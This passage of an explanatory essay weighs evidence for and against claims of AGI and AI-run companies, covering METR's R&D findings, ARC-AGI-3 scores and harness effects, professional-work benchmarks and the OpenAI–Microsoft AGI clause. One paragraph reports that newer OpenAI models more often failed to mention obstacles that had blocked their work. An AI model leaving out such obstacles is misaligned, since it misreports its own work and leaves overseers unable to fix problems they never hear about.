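Another objection is that AI companies can't keep expanding their use of computing at the recent rate. They have increased the computing they use for training several-fold a year, and some of the recent gains came from devoting more of it to reinforcement learning. That share can't exceed 100%, and total spending can't keep multiplying for many more years because it would soon reach trillions of dollars. If progress depends on computing, the doubling time should lengthen again.

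Supporters of this view reply that AI now does some of the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

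Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping. Progress comes from more computing and better software. If each had contributed half, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labour and experimental computing matter equally, tripling the rate of software improvement takes nine times as much labour. Because researchers find the easy ideas first, she settles on roughly ten times as much, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

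In that example, better software now accounts for three quarters of all progress. If the computing power used for training stopped growing, progress would at first continue at 1.5 times the old pace. The reply weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since software progress would eventually slow too because experiments also need computing power.

AI that speeds up research is still some way from replacing researchers. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, it found a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

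### Whether a company resembles a long task

Even a one-year time horizon might not mean that an AI could run a company for a year. METR counts a task as long only if it is a coherent piece of work that nobody could easily split up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new bug that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

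Running a shop combines the two. Answering a customer or paying an invoice takes minutes and depends little on earlier ones. Choosing what to stock depends on months of sales, promises to suppliers and what a competitor did last spring. A shop also has no final version to grade, and, unlike a broken program, its customers and competitors react to what it does.

This could make running a company either easier or harder than the length of the job suggests. A believer in the trend can say that most of the work is short tasks that agents already do well, and that a year-long horizon would be more than enough for the rest. But a shop needs all its short tasks done, including the rare ones where a mistake is ruinous, and a 50% horizon is weak evidence of how agents would do on those. The time horizon can't settle this, because none of METR's tasks involves running a company.

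### Measurements that would separate the curves

The two curves for the Remote Labor Index differ by 13 percentage points in February 2027 and 27 in May. On a set of 200 projects, chance alone could move a score by about seven points either way, so tests could clearly distinguish the curves in May and probably in February. The tests would have to use the same projects and judges, and comparable harnesses and effort settings, or a change in conditions could look like progress.

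Results on individual projects could hint earlier at whether the score will keep rising. A ceiling is likely if every new model fails at the same half of the projects, even with more time and better tools, but the score probably has room to rise if each new model completes some that all earlier models failed. Having other professionals redo the projects would show how a score of 50% or 90% compares with human work.

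It will take longer to tell how fast time horizons are growing. By April 2027, a 40-hour horizon would grow to about 154 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, and to 80 hours if it doubled every seven. An estimate from one model is too imprecise to distinguish these, since METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours. Several models together would give a better estimate, especially if METR timed more people on long tasks instead of relying on guesses about how long the tasks take.

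For predicting AI-run companies, the most useful data would be AI's success rate on real work at several firms, measured the same way every few months. Little such data exists yet. If the horizon on such work doubled about as fast as METR's, the gap Naam found would mean a delay of a year or two. If it kept doubling more slowly, METR's chart would be a poor guide to when an AI could run a business.

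## The view that present failures show the claims are far from true

Sceptics doubt that rising scores lead to AGI, because they think present systems lack abilities that more progress of the same kind won't supply. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue this in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to the Nature essay by Chen and his colleagues. They write that language models have no lasting goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning, and depend on people to set their tasks, evaluate the results and correct the errors. They call these limits "central rather than peripheral".

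According to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, researchers have to solve six problems before AGI is possible, and language models have made no progress on any of them. The six are hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability.

Continual learning, data efficiency and reliability matter most for running a company. Continual learning means keeping what one learns on the job. A language model stops changing when its training ends, so it keeps what it works out while running a shop only if the harness stores it as notes. Data efficiency means learning from few examples. A human shopkeeper may learn from a single bad supplier, while a language model's training takes far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

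Still, AI may be able to do human work even if it needs more data than humans do to learn it. Software can practise a task millions of times, and developers can pass on the result to every copy. But some work, such as opening a shop in a particular town, can't be practised that many times.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded to measure progress towards AGI, gives a more specific reason why some failures might last. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), today's reasoning models can automate a field only if they learned enough about it in training and answers can be checked exactly. Human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way. AI companies therefore have to pay for data and checking software one field at a time, starting where the returns are highest. A shop selling a new product to customers nobody has studied would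 meet neither condition.

### Weak and strong inferences from failure

AI's failure at a task today is weak evidence that it will keep failing for a long time, since AI has often learned to do things it couldn't do a year earlier. The evidence is much stronger if AI fails for a reason that more data, computing and training of the same kind can't remove. For example, no aeroplane in 1920 could cross the Pacific or reach the Moon. A better aeroplane crossed the Pacific eight years later, but better propeller aeroplanes could never have reached the Moon, because propellers need air.

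The foundation's first puzzle test, ARC-AGI-1, is a good example of a failure with such a reason. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, which takes people about 30 seconds. From 2019 to 2024, developers made language models much larger, but the larger models still failed to solve these puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that models without extra reasoning still did poorly in March 2026. The breakthrough came from OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. Leading models now score 98.5%.

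The people who said that larger models alone would not solve ARC-AGI-1 were right, but a new method solved it. Finding a design limit shows that AI needs a different design, but not how long that design will take to find. AI companies now spend a great deal of money looking for one.

### How errors add up over many decisions

Reliability is where the sceptics' case is easiest to put into numbers. Suppose an AI manager makes 1,000 consequential decisions in a year, about three a day, and has a 99.9% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the chance that it gets them all right is

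0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

or 37%. At 99% per decision, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. A 90% chance of a year without errors requires 99.99% per decision, and METR's figures from May imply even 99% only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

A human manager who was right 99.9% of the time would also have only a 37% chance of a perfect year. Companies survive such managers because people notice most of their errors and fix them before they do much harm. Agents might do the same. The table gives the chance that every error is fixed, still assuming that 99.9% of decisions are right the first time.

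| Share of errors repaired in time | 1,000 decisions | 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Fixing nine out of ten errors helps an agent as much as making 90% fewer. But an agent's checks may fail for the same reason as its decisions. A model that misreads a clause in a lease will probably misread it again when it checks its work. A different model, or a bank statement that doesn't match the agent's figures, is more likely to expose the error.

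There is some evidence that agents can catch their own errors. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played an unfamiliar maze game with guards and moving patrols. It wrote separate programs to find a path, handle combat and predict the patrols, then another to compare its predictions with what happened. A manager would use the same kind of comparison to discover that a price rise had backfired. But in a game, the player sees the result of each move at once, and the rules never change. Many of the games in this test also include an undo button.

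Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Nobody else can fix a problem that the agent doesn't report. Extra instructions in OpenAI's programming product, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions, so at least part of the fault can be fixed in the harness. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement, while the models gave confident answers. Those models are now old, but this habit would be a serious fault in a manager, since a confident agent has no reason to check its answers.

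These findings don't give a repair rate for business decisions, so they can't show which row of the table applies to an AI-run company.

### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, is a good test of the weak inference because models failed at it so completely. It consists of small, original computer games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning without instructions. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

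The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who finished the same level. The ratio is squared, so a player who takes twice as many actions earns a quarter of the credit. The human testers had one attempt at each game and received the same information as the AI, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished. The foundation therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person doesn't finish every one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones that count towards official scores.

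In March, the best model scored 0.5%. People can open an unfamiliar app and figure it out in a couple of minutes, wrote Harvey (2026), in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, but "Turns out AI can’t do that. At all." That was a reasonable description of the scores, but anyone who took it to mean that the skill was years away was soon wrong. These are the results of OpenAI's models on the private games:

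| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI was not alone. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, both in November.

Scores also rose quickly on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the original grid puzzles that came out in March 2025. The best entry in that year's competition, which restricts computing power, scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's winner scored 91.25%. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% outside the competition.

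Not every failure will end within six months. AI took about five years to beat ARC-AGI-1, and people remember the tests it beat quickly. But the three tests together show that a low score alone is a poor predictor of how long AI will keep failing.

### Why the harness made such a difference

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays of failing models. In July, OpenAI's researchers then looked at how GPT-5.6 Sol played and found much of the explanation for the low scores. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see a list of its moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000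 characters.

OpenAI changed both settings. The model kept its reasoning, and when the record grew too long, the software summarised it instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text. The adapted harness in the table does the same for Astra.

Part of the March failure therefore came from the test conditions. The popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% is also misleading, because the two models used different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made this mistake. It adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort.

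The headline goes too far, because OpenAI's models also improved enormously, from 0.2% to 70.3% in the standard harness. The adapted harness contains no advice about the games, which could have made the scores misleading. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that in early trials, a specially engineered harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. A harness that only preserves the player's memory is much less suspicious, especially as the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

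Which score matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants an AI to run a shop will use the best harness available, so the 100% score is more relevant to claims about AI-run companies. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where even GPT-6.2 Astra scores well below 100%.

### What the two sides conclude

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" the test. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone and admits that it had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even when it won. In the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

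In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also found the result impressive. He was pleased that Astra wrote down the objects and rules of a game in a compact symbolic notation, because he has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind. He said the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Marcus's reaction raises a difficulty for the strong inference. If Astra succeeded because OpenAI changed its design in the direction he recommended, he was right that the old design had a limit, but that limit no longer applies. If OpenAI only developed the old design further, it went further than sceptics expected. OpenAI credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which are familiar methods, but it hasn't published enough to show which explanation is right, as Marcus also complained.

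The result also weakens the claim that language models have made no progress on data efficiency, because Astra learned new games from less experience than most people needed. A sceptic can fairly reply that each game is short and that Astra's training had already used an enormous amount of data. But a company hiring a manager cares mainly about how quickly the manager learns the new job.

The models may have practised on similar games. The foundation thinks something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, on purpose or by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' code for colours, in which 3 means green, although nobody had told the model the code. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones to make such practice less useful. A sceptic who still suspects such practice can predict that the same models will do badly on unfamiliar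 problems in a new format.

### Professional work that models still mostly fail

Marcus's expectation about real-world tasks has held up better so far. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* ranks models on several kinds of professional work, including tax, which it tests with DAYJOB: Tax. The test has 50 assignments on individual returns, partnerships, estates and international tax, with 1,789 files in total. The agent has to search a client's records, notice issues the client may have overlooked and produce reliable work. An attempt passes only if it scores at least 95% on the marking scheme. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding what models lack.

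In a ranking from early November, before GPT-6.2 came out, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first, passing 10.8% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which had just beaten most people at unfamiliar games, passed 4.8%. Three models never passed.

A model with a 10.8% pass rate can still get most of the work right. Suppose a task is marked on 40 equal points, a model can miss two and still pass, and its chances on each point are independent. A model that earns 85% of the points on average will pass about 5% of the time. At 90% it will pass 22% of the time, and at 95% it will pass 68% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so the pass rate would rise less steeply, but a moderate gain in accuracy could still take a model from mostly failing to mostly passing.

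Scores on Surge's finance and healthcare tests have already risen quickly. Claude Opus 5, from July, passed 23.8% of attempts in finance and 22% in healthcare. Opus 5.5, from September, passed 42.5% and 48.3%.

Tax is also an odd choice for a sceptic who relies on the design-limit argument, because the rules are written down and many of the answers can be checked. The foundation expects AI companies to automate fields like this once they pay for the data. It may be harder to train models to spot what a client has overlooked. The ranking includes only models, so it doesn't show how often a human tax adviser would pass.

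Reading documents looks like a more persistent problem. In August, Marcus doubted that Astra would reliably extract numbers from arbitrary PDF files. On GDP.pdf, a Surge AI test made from documents and requests that experts deal with at work, Astra scored 34.2% and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 35%. The test requires reasoning as well as extraction, so these scores don't prove Marcus right, but a business could hardly rely on a model that scores this low to read its contracts and invoices.

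The slow progress is more informative than the low score. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, scored 30.7% on GDP.pdf, so OpenAI's models gained only about four points there by the end of September. Between the same two models, the finance score nearly tripled, from 11.8% to 33.5%. If several more generations improved at finance but not at reading documents, it would start to look as if something other than general ability was limiting their document scores. The cause might be a fault in the models or in the test, such as questions with no clear answer. Human experts could reveal a fault in the test by taking it themselves.

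### What a sceptic would have to name in advance

A sceptic who thinks that a failure will last should name its cause, because each possible cause leads to different predictions. For example, someone who thinks agents can't run shops because they don't learn on the job could predict that an agent will do no better in its sixth month than in its first. Researchers could test this by running one agent that keeps its notes and another that loses them every week, and comparing both with a new human manager. If the agent with notes improved as much as the human, inability to learn on the job would no longer be a good explanation for its failures.

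The sceptic also has to decide in advance which changes would count as a new design and which as ordinary progress. Notes in a harness could be either, and so could a model that keeps changing after its training. Otherwise, a sceptic can attribute any success to a new design, and a believer can call any new design ordinary progress. The test also has to specify the harness, because a 75% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 would have been met in November with one harness and missed with another.

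A testable prediction needs a deadline, but a deadline isn't enough. Marcus's bet with Brundage has a deadline and a list of tasks, but if AI misses the deadline, that alone won't show why. It helps more to predict which scores will stay low while others rise.

An invented tax code could test the claim that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of a field. Accountants and models would both get the tax law of an imaginary country, with a few worked examples, and then do assignments under that law and under real law. If the sceptics are right, the models' scores should fall much further than the accountants' under the invented law, and the difference should persist in later models even as they improve at real tax work. If it disappeared within a generation or two of models, sceptics would have to give up this explanation for the failures.

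## The view that the claims are too vague to test, and attempts to fix that

Believers and sceptics can agree on a test in advance and still disagree about whether passing it would amount to AGI. Some critics conclude that nobody can settle the argument, because "AGI" doesn't refer to an observable event. On this view, Astra's scores are evidence about Astra, but no score could show whether AGI has arrived.

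People trying to build AGI sometimes say much the same. In January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Kahn notes that at about the same time he told an interviewer that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". According to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), shortly before Astra's launch he again called it extremely ill-defined and nearly dismissed it as an irrelevant marketing term.

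### An event that nobody could observe

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a detailed case for this view in May 2025, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion proved that the Manhattan Project had succeeded and which changed world politics almost at once. They expect AGI to have no such clear moment of success and no such immediate effect. They think that no particular level of ability is especially significant, and that businesses will take decades to reorganise around AI, as they did with electricity and computers. In their view, if a company announced that it had built AGI, nobody would have a reason to act differently.

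They find a serious fault in every kind of definition of AGI. Some definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", depend on AI's effects on the world. They call it "a category error" to test for this in a laboratory, though a system that met the standard would certainly matter. Whether AI can outperform medical researchers, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Other definitions concern what happens inside the system, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect. Researchers can't observe that directly, and machines have passed behavioural tests such as the Turing test without such understanding. The most common definitions use benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making the system more useful.

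The point about effects on the world is a good one but goes too far. The Remote Labor Index, published five months later, measures whether AI outperforms people at one kind of paid work, without having to wait for the economy to change. It couldn't do this for jobs that depend on legal permission or a client's trust.

A term with a blurred boundary can still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, a pocket calculator isn't AGI on any definition, and a system that did every office job as well as the people who now do those jobs would be AGI on nearly all definitions. The vagueness makes it hard to classify systems in between, such as today's best models.

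The claim that AI can run a company is less vague. An accountant could check whether a shop made money and use its records to see who set the prices. The word "run" is still somewhat vague, since a human might step in once a day or once a year, but an observer can count how often that happens.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, also asks how anyone would know that AGI had arrived. It objects that benchmarks with grand names, such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, contain only closed questions with clear answers, while AI companies promise to cure cancer. It is most concerned that the vagueness benefits companies and governments. If AGI always seems about to arrive, companies can keep raising money for it, and governments have an excuse to delay dealing with AI's existing effects.

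Vagueness can mislead critics too. The institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. If the term has no clear meaning, it is hard to say what they thought was unlikely. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes Rebecca Johnson, a researcher who does not believe that Astra is AGI "because there is no sufficiently stable definition" to judge it by. That is a good reason to withhold judgement, but it is no better a reason to conclude that Astra isn't AGI than to conclude that it is.

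### Reading intelligence into a model's internal patterns

Researchers who look inside a model can find signs of intelligence too easily, according to Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*. They were responding to a 2023 paper by Gurnee and Tegmark about models including Llama 2. When such a model reads the name of a place, its artificial neurons produce numbers called activations. Gurnee and Tegmark used a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the place's location from those numbers:

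latitude ≈ w₁ × activation₁ + w₂ × activation₂ + …

They chose the weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) to fit places whose locations they knew. The predicted locations resembled a map, and the paper went viral as evidence that language models had learned literal maps of the world.

Altmeyer and colleagues extracted a rough map from an untrained neural network. They described each of 4,217 places with ten features, including latitude and longitude with random noise added, and another 490 features that were pure noise. They fed these into a network with 400 neurons and random weights. A probe fitted to 3,374 of the places could then roughly locate the other 843. The network had only scrambled its input, and the probe recovered enough of that input to draw the map.

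The comparison is a little unfair to Gurnee and Tegmark. Altmeyer and colleagues put the coordinates into the network's input, while Llama 2 received only names. Llama 2 must therefore have learned most of what it knew about locations in training. The experiment shows that a map inside a network isn't proof of understanding, but Llama 2's map may still be an achievement.

Altmeyer and colleagues found similar patterns in finance. They applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising many related series of numbers in a few, to the interest rates on US government bonds. The first two summaries closely tracked the overall level of rates and the gap between long-term and short-term rates. Economists find this useful, but they don't call the method intelligent.

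Their most striking experiment used a small language model that other researchers had trained to sort sentences from the US Federal Reserve by whether they favoured higher or lower interest rates. Probes of its activations predicted inflation about as well as a simple forecast from past figures. To test whether this meant the model understood the economy, they wrote similar sentences about birds, including a warning of a drift into "dovelation" if the number of doves fell. A model that understood prices should have ignored these. But the probe predicted higher inflation from sentences about rising bird numbers and lower inflation from sentences about falling ones, though the effect was somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices.

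They used only ten sentences of each type and picked half of those by hand after sorting the candidates by the probe's predictions, which probably exaggerated the effect. The model is tiny by today's standards, and a current one might not confuse doves with prices. Still, the method is sound. Researchers should check whether a pattern also appears in systems that nobody considers intelligent before treating it as a sign of intelligence. If it is just as common there, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it is not evidence of intelligence.

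This criticism concerns patterns inside models, so it doesn't apply to Astra's game scores or a shop's profits. Altmeyer and colleagues ask for more precise definitions and harder tests rather than concluding that AGI is untestable, and they place the burden of proof on whoever says that AGI is here.

### Scoring ten abilities against people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to define the term precisely. Under its definition, an AI is AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The paper's many co-authors include Marcus and Bengio.

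The paper relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human ability tests. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10% of the total score, and described tasks for the narrower skills within each. Anyone can try the tasks on a model and add up the points, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
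|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, with no score for any model from 2026.

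GPT-5's total score of 57% hides its zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it learns. Sceptics call this weakness a lack of continual learning. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that an extreme weakness in one ability usually impairs a person's overall functioning, and applies the same principle to AI.

One simple way to do this is to use the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. GPT-5 would then score 0%, because it has a zero for memory storage. A single point out of ten there would raise its geometric mean to 49%, but its ordinary average only from 57% to 58%. Testing GPT-5 can't show which kind of average is right.

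A system with full marks on every test scores 100% whichever average is used. It would have every tested mental ability of an educated adult, but it might still be unable to run a shop, since Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialised skills and say that their score doesn't directly predict automation. Conversely, an AI that scored zero for memory might run a shop well if its harness stored good notes.

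In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing AI directly with a sample of people. They also list ten abilities, but theirs include attention, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). Evaluators would give an AI system private tasks for each ability, and an independent party would audit the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system beats at each ability.

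Kahn reads the paper as suggesting that an AGI would have to match the median person in all ten abilities. If the abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 (2^10) would be above the median in all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share is larger, but most adults would still fail. An AI that falls below the median in one ability may have a weakness that matters at work, but it doesn't follow that it lacks general intelligence, unless most people lack it too.

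The paper's only profiles are of three hypothetical systems, because several of the abilities lack good tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), Google announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, social cognition and executive functions such as planning. A manager needs most of these abilities every day.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beat the median person in all ten abilities would probably do well in many real situations. But they treat a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, as separate from its abilities. An AI could understand a shop's accounts perfectly and still risk the rent money on a new product. They also say that anyone planning to use a system for a particular job still has to test it on that job.

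The same model can be AGI on one definition and far from it on another. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that AGI had arrived because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. GPT-4, one of the leading models of that year, scores 27% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. The two sides could agree on everything GPT-4 can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Agüera y Arcas separates the range of a system's abilities from their level and defines AGI by range alone, while Hendrycks and colleagues require both. Further tests of GPT-4 can show whether it meets either definition, but not which definition is better.

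### A job that a judge chooses

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026), an AI researcher and entrepreneur, proposes a test closer to ordinary work. A judge designs a job that lasts several days and can be done remotely. The AI and a skilled human each get a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. They might, for example, train as call-centre operators, then take calls and receive feedback. The AI passes if it does the job as well as the human. The judge doesn't reveal the job in advance, so developers can't tune a model to it as they can with a published benchmark.

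One pass would show that the AI can learn and do one job. Showing that it is general would take more passes, but perhaps not many more. If the organisers drew jobs at random from a list of all remote jobs, an AI that could do only half of them would pass five in a row about 3% of the time, so five straight passes would be good evidence that an AI can do most remote jobs. It would take 59 straight passes to show that it can do at least 95% of them.

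Ng lets the judge choose the job, which makes a result harder to interpret. The judge could pick the job the AI does worst, or one that suits it, depending on which result they wanted. Drawing jobs at random would solve this, although the two sides would first have to agree on a list of jobs.

A judge could ask the AI to run an online shop, so Ng's test could bear directly on claims about AI-run companies. But the test lasts only a few days, which is too short to find out whether a new supplier is reliable or whether customers will accept higher prices. As with the Remote Labor Index, someone other than the AI also decides what work needs doing.

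### The contract that depended on AGI

For nearly seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether AGI existed. In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies". According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Kahn adds that, according to reports at the time, OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when that had happened. OpenAI could therefore end Microsoft's rights by declaring that it had achieved AGI, and the only public definition was the loose one in OpenAI's charter.

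Microsoft and OpenAI adopted a financial definition of AGI in 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the agreement defined AGI as existing only when OpenAI had developed systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

The ability to generate $100 billion in profits is harder to check than the profits themselves, which an accountant can add up. OpenAI might have argued that it had a system with this ability long before it had earned the money. The sum also has little to do with intelligence. A popular phone can earn that much without being intelligent, and an AGI might never earn it if several companies had one and competed on price.

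In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would no longer have to share its revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. But Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner, so the companies had already replaced part of the AGI clause with a date.

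On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. On April 27, they announced that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman ended his September briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept connected with the company's mission, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, with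 Microsoft's share of the revenue at stake.

The history of the clause shows that two companies with a lot of money at stake did not want to rely on the ordinary meaning of AGI. They tried a profit figure, then a panel, and finally fixed dates. These changes don't prove that nobody can verify AGI. Willison's history mentions no declaration by OpenAI and no verdict from the panel, so the procedure may never have been tried, and the companies may have dropped the clause simply because both preferred predictable payments.

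The panel's verdict would have decided who owed money to whom. But the panel would have applied the contract's definition of AGI, so an outsider who rejected that definition could have accepted every finding and still denied that the system was AGI.

### When moving the goalposts is fair

Each side in the debate accuses the other of changing the standard to suit its argument. Musser writes that after machines beat people at chess and Go, the field redrew the boundary between human and machine to keep the two apart, and that AI companies are now trying to erase it. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* explains that most of the field later dropped physical tasks from the definition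 of AGI, because robots improved more slowly than software. By the original standard, a system that can't make a cup of coffee isn't AGI. More recently, some people have dropped computer tasks with no economic value as well.

Changing a test is a correction if the old one had a fault that would have mattered whatever the result, but it is an evasion if people accepted the test and decided that it never mattered only after an AI passed it. Kahn writes that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a live Turing test competition in 2014, though it lacked most human mental skills. Ng says that in another such competition, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges. A test that such programs can pass isn't a good test of general intelligence, and researchers were right to look for a better one.

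The timing of an objection can help show whether the objector is retreating from an earlier position. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", so it wasn't retreating when it declined to call Astra AGI. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* took a similar position on the earlier test, saying that a system must pass it to be AGI but may not be AGI even if it does.

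This is a reasonable way to treat any single test, since general intelligence requires many abilities. But a sceptic who proposes only tests of this kind can never be proved wrong, because there is always another ability to test. To avoid this, the sceptic has to say which set of tests would be enough, and should become less confident each time an AI passes one. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, another post on the forum, gives leading models' weak performance on the first two ARC-AGI tests as its first reason. Models now score above 95% on both. The prediction could still come true, but anyone who found that reason convincing should now be less confident in the prediction.

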